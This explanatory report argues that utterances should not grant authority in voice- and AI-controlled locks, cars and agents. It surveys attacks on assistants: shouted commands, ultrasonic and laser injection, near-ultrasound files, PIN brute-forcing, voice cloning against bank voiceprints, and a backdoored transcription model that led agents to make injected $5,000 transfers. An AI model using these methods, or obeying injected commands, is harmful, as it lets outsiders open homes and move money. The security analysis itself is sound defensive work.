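# Why Spoken or Typed Language Should Never Confer Authority in AI-Controlled Physical Systems

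## What does it mean for words to carry authority?

AI agents are language models connected to tools, so what a model writes can send a bank transfer or open a garage door. People direct these agents in ordinary speech or text. Any such input counts as an utterance, whoever or whatever produced it, because a microphone picks up a television as readily as a householder. The position that language should never confer authority holds that an utterance can convey what somebody wants, but permission to do it must come from elsewhere, such as a key, a setting the owner made earlier or a signed digital credential. Operating-system designers worked out most of the underlying ideas between the 1960s and the 1980s to protect files. Locks, cars and robots that take spoken requests raise the same problem with more at stake.

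### One request, from microphone to bolt

Suppose someone says "unlock the front door" in a house with a smart lock. The request's path is easiest to follow in Home Assistant, an open-source home-automation system whose developers document its internals. Home Assistant's *Assist pipelines* lists four stages: wake-word detection, which runs until it detects a trigger phrase; speech to text; intent recognition; and text to speech for the reply. The microphone and the recognition model that turn sound into text make up the speech front end. It passes on only the detected text, without anything in the sound that might distinguish one speaker from another.

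The third stage works on that text. Home Assistant tries to match it to a known command, and an owner can add a large language model as a fallback. These models are good at untangling misunderstood words, according to Home Assistant's *Next iteration of our Voice Assistant is here* (2025). To act on a request, the model produces a tool call, which names a function and gives the arguments to run it with. Home Assistant validates the arguments and passes them to the function with a short context record. Among other things, the record identifies the device the person spoke to, the language and the assistant handling the request. A developer can use it to offer the model fewer tools in the kitchen than in the hall, but the record has no field for the speaker's voice, and nothing else in it distinguishes the owner from a guest using the same microphone.

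Commercial systems have a similar gap further along. In Amazon's *Alexa.LockController Interface 3*, the specification that lock makers implement for Alexa, the Unlock message carries an identifier for the door, an account token and an empty payload. The lock maker's software can tell which account the message belongs to, and nothing about who spoke. (Unlocking is off by default; someone has to enable it in the Alexa app first.)

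The lock itself can also make a check before its motor draws the bolt. Matter is a shared standard for smart-home devices, and matter.js' *node.behaviors.DoorLockInterface.Base*, the documentation for one implementation of it, describes an unlock command with an optional code. If the setting that requires the code is on, the lock must refuse any command without it, according to the passage of the standard that the user shun1017 quotes on Google's Nest forum.

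| Stage | What reaches it | What it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone and wake word | Sound | Who is speaking, and whether they are addressing the device |
| Speech recognition | Sound | Who is speaking |
| Language model | Text | What the person wants |
| Tool call | Function name, arguments, device ID | Whether this microphone may reach this door |
| Lock controller | Door ID, account token, perhaps a code | Whether the command comes with the right credential |
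| Bolt | Electric current | Nothing |

The order of the rows causes much of the trouble. The stages that have the audio run before the request has been identified as one about a lock, and by the time it has been, the audio is gone. A designer can carry evidence about the speaker forward, but has to do so on purpose. Some newer systems feed a representation of the sound straight into the language model, so the voice does reach that stage. In a survey of such systems, *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) warn that perceiving speech correctly does not establish where it came from, whether the speaker was addressing the agent, or whether the instruction has any authority.

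### Intent, authentication, authorization, authority

Intent is what a person wants done, whether or not they are allowed to have it done. Authentication is checking who or what is making a request. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it more narrowly, as a person proving that they possess and control something bound to their account. Authorization is deciding whether to permit a particular action. NIST calls it "a decision to grant access". Authority is the permission that makes a system carry out an action when asked.

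The same request from different speakers shows that intent, authentication, authorization and authority can occur separately. A courier calls "unlock the front door" through the letterbox because he wants to leave a parcel in the hall. His intent is clear and honest, but he is neither authenticated nor authorized, and his words have no authority. When the householder's nine-year-old says the same words, the system correctly identifies the child but should refuse the request, because the parents don't allow children to open the door. During a party, the owner sets the door to open for anybody until midnight, so the software can authorize a request without authenticating the speaker. Finally, a character in a film says the line, the assistant attaches the account token as usual, and the door unlocks. Nobody wanted this to happen, but the sound from the television had authority in the only sense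 that matters for a lock, because it caused the bolt to move.

Wang and colleagues put the dependency into symbols. Let *x* be the sound and *c* the context. A function G estimates the speaker ŝ and the intended addressee d̂, and a policy P uses those estimates to decide on a requested operation *u*:

(ŝ, d̂) = G(x, c)

â = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c)

The same policy would return *a* if it were given the true speaker and addressee. A security failure occurs when â = 1 but *a* = 0, meaning the system permits something it would have refused with the correct inputs. An imitated voice causes this failure by making the speaker estimate ŝ wrong, and an overheard conversation causes it by making the addressee estimate d̂ wrong.

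Under this definition, a system whose policy ignores both speaker and addressee never fails, because â and *a* are always equal. This holds even if a burglar talks his way in. The fault then lies in P, which somebody chose. Many arguments about whether a voice assistant was "hacked" depend on whether the system misjudged the speaker or was never set up to take the speaker into account.

### The deputy and the capability

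In the film example, the authority belonged to the assistant. *Childproofing the Control Plane* (2026) points out that connecting a general-purpose agent such as OpenClaw to Home Assistant grants it "dynamic authority" over door locks, garage doors and alarm systems as well as lights. Anyone who can steer the agent can then use that authority. Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program in this position, one that is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

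The name dates from 1988, when Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there wrote statistics about the use of language features to a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler held the necessary licence and allowed the write, destroying the billing records.

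The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written. The user had no right to overwrite the billing file but could do so through the compiler, which did have that right. Hardy explains that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Screening for forbidden file names doesn't solve the problem, because some users have legitimate reasons to use the directory and the set of sensitive files keeps growing. Hardy's last written statement of the rules for opening a file needed fourteen boolean operators. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

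In a home, the agent corresponds to the compiler and the front door to the billing file. The owner gave the agent control of the lock so that it could serve the household, but a stranger at the letterbox names the door to open. Telling the model which sentences to distrust is like screening file names, and this defence has to withstand prompt injection, which is text or sound from an outsider that a model treats as an instruction.

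Hardy's remedy was the capability. *Early Capability Architectures* traces the word to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT used it in their design for a hypothetical operating-system supervisor. In that design, every computation carries a list of capabilities, each of which points to one object and states what the computation may do with it, such as read a segment of memory but not write to it. If Tymshare's compiler had worked this way, it would have held one capability for the statistics file, and the user would have handed over another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability to hand over for it, and typing the file's name would have had no effect.

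A capability joins the name of a thing to the permission to use it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this property "no designation without authority" in *Capability Myths Demolished*. They contrast it with ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it, and which they compare to doors without keys that open by magic for anyone deemed worthy. A voice-controlled lock works almost literally this way. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different. But Miller and colleagues warn that even a program with capabilities risks becoming a confused deputy again if it tries every key it holds at every door.

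The sentence "Unlock the front door" specifies an object and an operation, but it doesn't establish that the speaker has permission to unlock the door. Adding "I'm the owner" or "you have my permission" doesn't change this, since a burglar can say those words too.

### Requests, secrets and voices

Speech can also carry evidence about the speaker. Suppose an owner says "unlock the front door, 4711". The first four words are a request, which works through its meaning, so "Let me in at the front" or a French translation would do as well. Anyone who speaks the language can make that request.

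The digits are a spoken secret. They must match a stored value exactly, and nobody has to understand them. NIST counts a password as an authenticator, something a person possesses and controls, and a PIN is the same kind of object whether it is spoken or typed. Amazon's *Alexa.AuthorizationController Interface 1.0*, which covers actions such as unlocking a car, handles the PIN as a credential and puts it in a separate Authenticate message. The message has one field for the type of credential (a four-digit PIN is the only valid type) and another for its value.

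The owner said all this in her own voice. A biometric check compares the sound of her voice with the system's stored record of it, so the check would work just as well if she had said something else.

So only the request is purely language. A door that opens to a spoken PIN is consistent with the word "never" in this report's title, because permission there depends on knowing the secret. It may still be a poor arrangement. People nearby can hear a spoken PIN, and Wang and colleagues note that replay, speech synthesis and voice conversion can all reproduce the features that identify a speaker. Engineers can measure such weaknesses in a credential and sometimes fix them, but a bare request has no comparable strength to measure.

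### The strict rule, the graded rule and a guest who says "lights on"

Under the strict rule, no utterance by itself adds to a system's permissions. The graded rule differs in that an utterance can be enough to authorize an action whose possible harm is below a set limit.

A dinner guest can turn on the lights by saying "lights on" without breaking the strict rule, because the owner has already given anyone in the room permission to do so. The guest has no account or PIN, and the system has never heard the voice before. In Home Assistant, voice commands can reach a device only after the owner exposes it. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that voice commands could otherwise inadvertently control locks and garage doors. An owner who adds an AI agent can also choose between "No control" and "Assist", according to Home Assistant's *Create a personality with AI*. Under "No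 control", the guest can still chat with the agent, but the same words won't turn on the lights.

One can test for this by listing everything the system is allowed to do before and after the utterance. "Lights on" leaves the list unchanged. "From now on, let me control the heating too" would add to it, and the strict rule forbids the system from adding to the list because of something said, even by the owner. Home Assistant places a similar restriction on its widest set of AI tools, the one that reaches everything. That set works only for administrators, and not for voice satellites, the microphone units that people place around a house.

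The two rules differ on devices the owner has not dealt with. If the guest asks to turn on a new lamp that nobody has exposed to voice control, the strict rule keeps it off until the owner acts, while the graded rule lets it come on because a lamp can do very little damage. The graded rule is more convenient, but it requires someone to estimate harm in advance, even though a device's use can change. For example, a smart plug that seems harmless may later power a space heater.

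The strict rule has a weakness too. An owner can enable voice control for the front door, just as she did for the lights. If a stranger then opens the door by shouting, the rule hasn't been broken, because the permission existed before anyone spoke. The rule specifies where permission must come from, but not which permissions are wise to give to everyone within earshot. It does give the owner a setting she can find and switch off before a stranger arrives.

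*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) applies something close to the strict rule to software agents. A language model proposes a short-lived permission for the task, and a verifier, which is ordinary deterministic software that checks credentials and limits before an action happens, accepts or refuses it. (NIST uses "verifier" for whoever confirms a person's identity.) The proposed permission can narrow what the user authorized but never widen it. On 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from four existing test suites, the verifier let nothing unsafe through. When the researchers made it treat every source of text as equally trustworthy, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94 per cent). These tests were replays, and the researchers leave attackers who adapt to the design for later work.

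The system reads the upper limit of the user's authority from structured fields in the user's own message, such as selected files and named destinations, and assumes that no attacker can write there. This assumption matters more for speech. It is reasonable for a keyboard behind a login, but a kitchen microphone accepts input from anyone who can make a noise near it.

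## How have voice assistants been made to obey someone other than their owner?

Since 2016, a neighbour, several television advertisements and a number of university laboratories have activated voice assistants without their owners' request. Some attacks needed only a loud voice, while others required an ultrasonic transmitter, a laser with a clear view of the device, or a way to play a sound file inside the home. The most recent attack, from October 2026, depends on tampering with the speech recognition model before anyone installs it. The older tests used products that are now several years old, so their distances and success rates are out of date, but some of the weaknesses remain.

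### A loud voice

In 2016 a neighbour unlocked a Missouri man's front door by shouting "Hey Siri, unlock the front door" from outside. The owner, whom the security company Sophos names as Marcus, was pulling out of his driveway when the neighbour ran up to borrow some flour. Marcus stopped to go back inside, but the neighbour said he would let himself in. An iPad Pro in the living room, which ran the house through Apple's HomeKit system, picked up the shout and unlocked the door's August smart lock.

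Apple responded by recommending that all users turn on a passcode. Marcus objected that nobody wants to walk over to a voice-controlled hub and type a PIN, and removed the lock instead. At the time, Amazon's Alexa could lock a door but not unlock one, though Amazon has since added unlocking as an option.

One anecdote doesn't reveal how often a shout works. Walker, Zhang and colleagues measured it in *BarrierBypass* (2023), using a second-generation Amazon Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini. They played the wake word and the command "Disarm", which a burglar might use on an alarm, from the other side of a door, a window and two sample walls. With twelve voices (six recorded from people and six synthetic), three loudness levels and ten tries at each setting, they made 7,200 attempts. At the loudness of normal conversation, no command got through. At 85 decibels, a level they reached with a cheap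 portable loudspeaker, the average success rates for the command were:

| Barrier | Echo Dot, synthetic voices | Echo Dot, recorded people | Home Mini, synthetic voices | Home Mini, recorded people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, device 0.1 m behind it | 87% | 85% | 95% | 65% |
| Door, device 2 m behind it | 68% | 3% | 10% | 17% |
| Window, device 0.1 m behind it | 28% | 2% | 28% | 5% |
| Wall without insulation | 38% | 15% | 67% | 60% |
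| Wall with insulation | 35% | 0% | 52% | 28% |

The paper's headline success rate of 100 per cent is for the best single voice in each setting. That is a fair measure of a prepared attacker, who can test voices beforehand on the same model of smart speaker. The best voice reached 100 per cent through a door with the device up to two metres behind it. Windows were much harder to attack through, and moving the device half a metre back from the glass stopped every attempt. The researchers also mounted a loudspeaker on a drone. With a quiet drone, success rates reached 100 per cent on the Echo Dot and 90 per cent on the Home Mini.

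All of these tests used a one-word command in quiet rooms, and the researchers expect longer commands to be harder. They report no response from Amazon or Google. Their suggested defences include heavier walls and placing the speaker far from doors and windows.

Plain speech can also reach an assistant through a television, without anyone standing outside the home. Walker and colleagues mention advertisements that accidentally issued commands to assistants, and cite a 2017 Associated Press report on a Burger King advertisement. They don't say how many devices responded, but these cases show that an assistant can act on a stranger's words even when nobody is attacking it.

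### Sound above the range of hearing

Anyone at home can hear a shouted command, which is a problem for the attacker. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) avoided this by moving the command into ultrasound, which people can't hear. Microphone circuits slightly distort strong signals, and the distortion recreates the original speech inside the device. The software then processes it like any other voice.

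The researchers tried their silent commands on 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems, and the attack worked on nearly all of them. The commands made an iPhone start a video call, put a phone into airplane mode and changed the navigation in an Audi. The longest range was 175 centimetres, on an iPhone 4s. An Amazon Echo responded from 165 centimetres, but the Audi's microphone had to be within 10 centimetres. The test phrase for the Echo was "Open the back door", but the researchers tested only whether Alexa recognised the words, and no door opened. Background noise also reduced recognition. An Apple Watch recognised the airplane-mode command every time against office noise, 80 per cent of the time against café noise and 30 per cent against street noise.

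Other researchers later extended the range to about 7.6 metres with an array of 61 speakers, according to a review of earlier work in *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020). Beyond that distance, the transmitter itself leaked audible speech.

Manufacturers can defend against ultrasonic commands through both hardware and software. Zhang and colleagues found that the iPhone 6 Plus resisted their commands well, and they recommended microphones that suppress ultrasonic frequencies. Software can also help detect an attack. According to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), a research system called EarArray detected inaudible commands with 99 per cent accuracy. But these proposals have not ended the problem. *SUAD* (2025) describes an attack that sends ultrasound through solid material instead of air, along with a new defence. *A Portable and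 Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) describes an attack that relies on the same microphone distortion as the 2017 work.

### A laser and a line of sight

Sugawara and colleagues found that the small microphones in phones and smart speakers also respond to light. When a laser beam's brightness varies in the same way as a recorded voice, a microphone it hits produces the corresponding audio signal. The researchers tested 17 devices that ran Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant or Facebook's Portal assistant. They counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised every test command three times in a row.

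The laser attack worked on every device at close range. With no more power than a legal laser pointer, it also worked on a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the length of the longest corridor the team could safely use. Phones and tablets needed a stronger beam from 5 to 20 metres away. Success fell sharply with distance on a Google Home Mini, which recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres. In a more realistic trial, the team aimed the laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on a fourth-floor windowsill 75 metres away, and the command got through a closed double-glazed window.

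These tests measured whether the assistants recognised a command, and the researchers looked separately at what a recognised command could open. They connected a Google Home to an August Smart Lock Pro, which required a PIN. Google left the PIN check to the lock maker, and August set no limit on wrong guesses. A program with a synthetic voice spoke one code after another, at about 13 seconds each, until the door unlocked. Trying every four-digit code would take 36 hours. This test used ordinary sound, although a laser could deliver the same guesses from outside. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before it required the phone app. Garage-door openers often had no PIN.

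The researchers had mixed results with cars. Through an unofficial add-on linked to the owner's Tesla account, voice commands unlocked the doors and trunk of a Model S without a PIN, but could not start the car unless the key was nearby. Ford's own Google Assistant service required a PIN but again did not limit guesses. The researchers opened the doors and started the engine of a Ford, but the engine cut out as soon as they shifted out of "Park".

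The researchers shared these findings with Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, August, Ford and Tesla before making them public on 4 November 2019. The paper doesn't record what the companies changed. A light-based attack needs a line of sight to the device, so closed blinds stop it. A thick cloth cover over the microphone may also work.

### A file that plays inside the home

Zhang and colleagues had warned that someone could hide silent commands in an online video, so that the viewer's own speakers would play them. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023) developed an attack of this kind in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*. In a conference talk, they said their question was whether DolphinAttack could work remotely. Their commands use frequencies near the upper limit of human hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can still play. *Uncovering the unheard* (2023), an announcement from UTSA, where two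 of the three work, lists Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana among the targets.

The loudspeaker can belong to the phone under attack or to another device nearby. In *The NUIT Attack Uses Near-Ultrasound Audio to Silently Command Your Voice Assistant*, Chen gives the examples of a smart television playing a YouTube video and a Zoom participant who unmutes and sends a command to the phone next to someone else's computer. Gizmodo lists unlocking doors and disabling alarms among the possible commands. Whether a door would open depends on what the owner has connected and whether the lock requires more than the command.

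*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that an Echo carries out commands in audio it plays itself, so an attack needs no second device. An attacker who gets the speaker to play a suitable file can issue any command the Echo permits, and the device executed 99 per cent of such commands correctly. The researchers confirmed that they could control household appliances, buy unwanted items, tamper with linked calendars and eavesdrop on the user. They could also keep control for long periods.

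This attack should be the easiest to prevent, because the Echo's software has a copy of everything it sends to its own loudspeaker. The attack's reliability suggests that the software did not effectively check whether a command came from the room or from the Echo itself.

### The owner's own voice

In all of these attacks an outsider supplies the sound. In *You Are the Trigger*, published in October 2026, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues at Imperial College London instead altered a speech recognition model so that it produces a false transcript whenever one chosen person speaks. It transcribes everyone else more or less normally. The chosen person says ordinary things in her ordinary voice, and the attacker need not be near her or send any sound to her device.

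The researchers first trained the model to tell speakers apart, which transcription doesn't normally require, and then trained it to link one person's voice to altered transcripts. Their main target was the actor Judi Dench. They used two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of synthetic speech in her voice, and tested the model on real recordings from sessions not used in training.

In the simplest test, the model was supposed to replace whatever one actor said with a fixed phrase. OpenAI's Whisper-medium did so for 90.2 per cent of her clips and 1.7 per cent of other people's. Nvidia's Parakeet did so for 97.0 per cent of her clips and none from other speakers in the same collection. Whisper-medium was less consistent when four other actors were the targets, averaging 50 to 68 per cent. A subtler version, which added or removed a "not" to reverse the meaning, succeeded on only 35 per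 cent of the clips where it was possible.

The bank test used an added instruction. The altered model appended a request for a $5,000 transfer to the transcript of what the target had actually said. The researchers passed the transcript, as the user's message, to an otherwise normal agent with banking tools in a sandbox, where no real money could move. A fixed program then checked whether the agent had made the transfer. They compared two speech front ends and four agents:

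| | Whisper-medium | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|
| False request appeared, target speaking | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| False request appeared, others speaking | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o then made the transfer | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Opus then made the transfer | 82.3% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet then made the transfer | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku then made the transfer | 47.9% | 48.9% |

The last four rows count only transcripts in which the false request had appeared, up to 32 from each of three training runs. With Whisper-medium, this works out at very roughly 45 to 77 per cent of all the target's clips ending in a transfer, depending on the agent. The GPT-4o figure for Whisper-medium is shaky, with a standard deviation of 40.7 percentage points between runs. (The paper's abstract gives 96.9 per cent for insertion and up to 87.5 per cent for the transfer, which don't match these detailed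 results.)

The instruction arrived in the user's own message, unlike one hidden in a web page, which comes from outside the conversation. The agents had no other record of what she had said, so it would be unfair to call them careless. Checking the speaker's voice would not have helped, because the voice was genuine.

The attack has serious limits. The attacker must tamper with the model during fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a task, and so must be a corrupt supplier, an insider or someone who has broken into the training process. The study covers five targets from one collection of recordings. Tampering also raised Whisper-medium's word error rate on one standard benchmark from 6.7 to 13.2 per cent, which a careful buyer might notice.

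Further training on clean data removed the fault from Whisper-medium almost completely. In tests of the fixed phrase with two of the other actors, its success rate fell from 55 and 66 per cent to no more than 2.3 per cent, even when the new data was unrelated to those actors. A company that adapted the model for its customers could therefore remove the fault without learning of it. The fault was harder to remove from Qwen. Unrelated clean data lowered the rate from 42 to 19 per cent for one actor but only from 51 to 46 per cent for the other, and it reached zero for both only when the new data included their voices. Krčo and colleagues conclude that the threat is mainly to models that people install as supplied.

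### What the devices checked

The attacks exploit quite different physics but much the same flaw: each device acted on a command it recognised without checking where the command came from. Sugawara and colleagues call the underlying assumption a "proximity-based threat model", in which anyone close to the device counts as legitimate and walls, locked doors and closed windows keep everyone else out. In effect, the devices relied on the house for access control, which can be bypassed by a shout through the door, a laser through the window or a video on the television.

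Voice assistants sometimes failed to use available evidence about where a command came from. Every device in the laser tests had more than one microphone. Speech reaches all of them, while the beam struck only one, yet no device required the signals to match. Google Home and Alexa speakers refused purchases from voices they did not recognise but let those voices unlock doors. The researchers presume the devices refused the purchases because they couldn't determine which account to bill.

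Most of the proposed fixes block only one kind of attack. A light-proof barrier over the microphone doesn't stop ultrasound, and thicker walls don't stop an Echo from obeying a file it plays to itself. Sugawara and colleagues also suggest having the device ask a random question before it acts. This would stop more attacks, because the attacker has to hear the question and reply, but a neighbour at the door may well hear it. Wang and colleagues still list the provenance and authority of instructions among the unresolved problems of audio agents in 2026.

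In several tests, though, the system stopped the attacker by requiring something that sound could not provide. The Tesla would not start without its key nearby. By the time of the laser study, the Siri and Alexa phone apps would unlock a front door only after the user had unlocked the phone, much as Apple had advised Marcus to arrange on his iPad. Spoken PINs gave less protection where the lock or car maker allowed unlimited guesses, but limiting guesses can fix that particular fault.

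### Nearness and special equipment

A sceptic can fairly reply that most of these attacks require someone to stand close to the house or own unusual equipment, and that burglars have simpler options. DolphinAttack worked at less than two metres, and the window attack failed when the speaker stood half a metre from the glass. Walker and colleagues cite the view that a burglar is much more likely to break in than to attempt complex hacking, as well as a 2021 survey which found that many of the hidden-command attacks in the research literature would not work in real settings. The laboratory studies show that attacks are possible, but none documents a crime, so they don't show how often attacks happen.

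The need for equipment is the weaker part of the reply, because these attacks can be done with inexpensive equipment or none. Marcus's neighbour used none, and Walker and colleagues used a cheap loudspeaker. The portable version of DolphinAttack ran from a smartphone with less than $3 of extra parts, though its range was only 27 centimetres. The laser attack worked with about $350 of parts, not counting a laptop, and this cheaper setup also reached 110 metres with a telephoto lens.

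Nearness matters more, but it protects purchases and bank transfers better than front doors. Someone who wants to get through a front door will be standing at it anyway, so having to be within earshot doesn't hinder him. Having to come to the house would be a real obstacle to someone attempting a purchase or a bank transfer, but NUIT and *Alexa versus Alexa* remove it by using loudspeakers the victim already owns, and one video or broadcast can reach many homes at once. The altered speech model needs no loudspeaker. An attacker has to get into a supplier's training process, which is probably harder than buying a laser, but a single compromised model could go out to every customer who installs it.

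## Is recognising the speaker's voice enough to authorise an action?

The neighbour in Missouri got in because nothing in the house compared his voice with the owner's. Speaker verification software makes this comparison, and telephone services have used it with the public for years. The US broker Charles Schwab was already promising its callers "No more PINs" in *Schwab voice ID Service* (2014). The software is good at rejecting strangers who don't try to sound like the customer. But since 2017 reporters have got past it at four British banks and an Australian benefits agency, once with a twin's help and otherwise with synthetic copies of their own voices.

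### A score and a threshold

Customers first have to enrol, so that software can reduce a recording of their voice to a voiceprint, a set of measurements of features such as sound and rhythm. Callers to Australia's Centrelink say "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times, according to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*. HSBC's customers say "My voice is my password" up to five times, according to the bank's *Telephone banking*. Chase needs no set phrase and creates the voiceprint while its staff deal with the customer's enquiry, according to its *Security as unique as your voice*. On later calls, the software measures the caller's voice and scores how closely it matches the voiceprint.

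Nobody says a phrase exactly the same way twice, and phone lines add noise, so even the right person never matches perfectly. The operator therefore has to set a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. In Amazon's call-centre product it was a whole number from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*. For a threshold *t*, two error rates follow:

false match rate: FMR(*t*) = P(score ≥ *t*, given that somebody else is speaking)

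false non-match rate: FNMR(*t*) = P(score < *t*, given that the enrolled person is speaking)

Raising *t* lowers the first and raises the second. As an invented example of how large this trade-off can be, suppose the owner's scores average 70 and strangers' scores average 30, both on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that a cloned voice (synthetic speech modelled on recordings of the owner) averages 65, with the same spread.

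| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Owner refused | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 93% |
| 60 | 0.13% | 16% | 69% |
| 67.2 | 0.01% | 39% | 41% |

Moving from the top row to the bottom makes the check about 230 times better at rejecting strangers, but it then rejects the owner four times in ten and still accepts four clones in ten. A clone scores nearly as well as the owner, so any threshold high enough to reject most clones will also reject the owner.

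Operators usually prefer a low false match rate (FMR), because a customer whom the software wrongly refuses can try again. But an impostor can also try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false match in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − FMR)ⁿ. At the loosest setting in the table, a stranger with eight attempts has a 17 per cent chance of being accepted.

### The American rule against voice

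In July 2025 NIST ruled out voice as a way to verify people logging in to US government services. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) makes no exceptions: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." Fingerprints, faces and irises remain acceptable, but only together with a physical authenticator, such as a device that holds a secret key. Agencies must also offer a login method that uses no biometrics.

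For the biometrics it does allow, NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group, and recommends a false non-match rate below 5 per cent. No threshold in the invented example meets both. A threshold of about 53.6 refuses the owner 5 per cent of the time but accepts 0.9 per cent of strangers, more than ninety times the limit. For a threshold to meet both, the owner's average would have to be about 5.4 standard deviations above the strangers', instead of 4.

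Testers measure the 1 in 10,000 rate on "zero-effort" impostors, people who present their own face or finger and make no attempt to resemble the account holder. A product could meet the requirement and still accept every cloned voice. Temoshok and colleagues' first reason for limiting biometrics of all kinds is that the rate doesn't account for active impersonation. They add that biometric characteristics aren't secrets, since people can often obtain them online or without consent, and that few products offer a way to cancel a stolen one as a bank cancels a password. The sentence about voice comes from their passage on detecting faked samples, which makes such detection compulsory for faces.

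NIST wrote these rules for authentication over a network and expressly excluded physical access, such as entry to a building. Banks don't have to follow them, and a lock that opens to its owner's voice doesn't violate them. But the reasons behind the rules also apply to locks, because a householder's voice is no more secret at the front door than on the phone, and a burglar with a recording of it is not a zero-effort impostor.

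### Reporters who broke into their own accounts

HSBC introduced its Voice ID in 2016 and said it measured 100 characteristics of a voice. The following year the BBC reporter Dan Simmons enrolled, and his non-identical twin Joe phoned the bank and mimicked him. Joe failed seven times and got in on the eighth. He could see balances and recent transactions, and the bank offered to let him move money between accounts, though he couldn't withdraw any. A colleague of Dan's deliberately failed 20 times in 12 minutes without HSBC stopping the attempts.

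HSBC answered that twins have similar voiceprints. That is a reasonable defence for a bank, since few customers have a twin who would try to break into their account. It would be weaker for a lock or a smart speaker, because the people most likely to be nearby are the owner's relatives. Allowing unlimited attempts was a clear mistake that is easy to correct.

By 2023, fooling a bank's voice check no longer required a twin. Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* describes how a reporter recorded about five minutes of his own speech, cloned his voice with a free online service and played the clone to Lloyds Bank. The bank rejected the clone several times before accepting it, and the reporter also had to enter a date of birth. He could then see balances and a list of recent transactions and transfers.

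A journalist at Guardian Australia then repeated the experiment on his own Centrelink account with four minutes of speech, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. An impostor would also need the customer number that callers have to enter. This case matters more than the Lloyds one in one respect, because the cloned voice was accepted even though Services Australia had said that its system included liveness detection, a test of whether the voice comes from a live person.

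In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl describes how Santander and then Halifax let her in on the first attempt in 2024 when she played a clone of her voice saying the pass phrase. The clone was built from a radio interview she had given. She first used studio loudspeakers, but an iPad's speaker at her kitchen table also worked. Both calls came from her registered phone number, so a criminal would have had to steal her phone and keep it unlocked, which she calls "not straightforward, but very possible".

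In each of these single tests, the tester or the tester's brother owned the account and knew the personal details. None of the testers took any money out. The tests can't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many reporters tried something similar, failed and wrote nothing. They do show that the strongest claims for voiceprints are wrong. HSBC still told customers, in a May 2026 version of its telephone banking page, that fraudsters may steal a security number but "can't replicate your voice".

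Kassis and Hengartner, computer scientists in Canada, bypassed voice authentication up to 99 per cent of the time within six tries, according to the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* (2023). This was their best result, not a typical one. A careful operator could also allow fewer than six tries, although HSBC had allowed at least 20.

Speech researchers have since come to use voice cloning routinely. Krčo and colleagues trained their altered transcription models mostly on synthetic speech in Judi Dench's voice, and the models still picked out genuine recordings of her. The study didn't test a bank's software, and the few real recordings in the training data may have helped, but the result suggests that the cloned voice had much of what a machine uses to tell her from other people.

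How much speech an attacker needs is uncertain. Finextra's *Starling warns of rise in voice cloning scams* repeats Starling Bank's claim that three seconds are enough to clone a voice, but the bank was warning about calls that fool friends and relatives. The reporters who fooled voiceprint software in 2023 used four or five minutes of speech.

### Who still uses voiceprints

Voice authentication remained in use after the tests. On a page updated on 9 November 2026, Services Australia still invites Centrelink callers to create a voiceprint and says the system can detect impersonators and recordings. Halifax also still uses voice recognition, but refused it to a customer who asked for it in November 2025. An ombudsman sided with the bank in 2026, observing in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6253088* that the software is not "suitable or effective for every customer". In the United States,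 Chase was still advertising Voice ID in mid-2026, and Piedmont Advantage Credit Union, a small lender, planned to adopt it at the start of that year, according to its *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!*.

Suppliers have made the clearest withdrawals from voice authentication. Amazon set 20 May 2026 as the end of support for its call-centre Voice ID, according to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*. Google removed its equivalent, Speaker ID, from its website in 2025, according to Mitchell's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (2025). The consultant Matt Smallman told Mitchell that both companies had sold cheap, "good enough" products without the fraud watchlists and synthetic-speech detection that large banks want. He said the risk to the companies' reputations grew as synthetic speech became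 harder to detect. OpenAI advised businesses in 2024 to phase out voice-based authentication.

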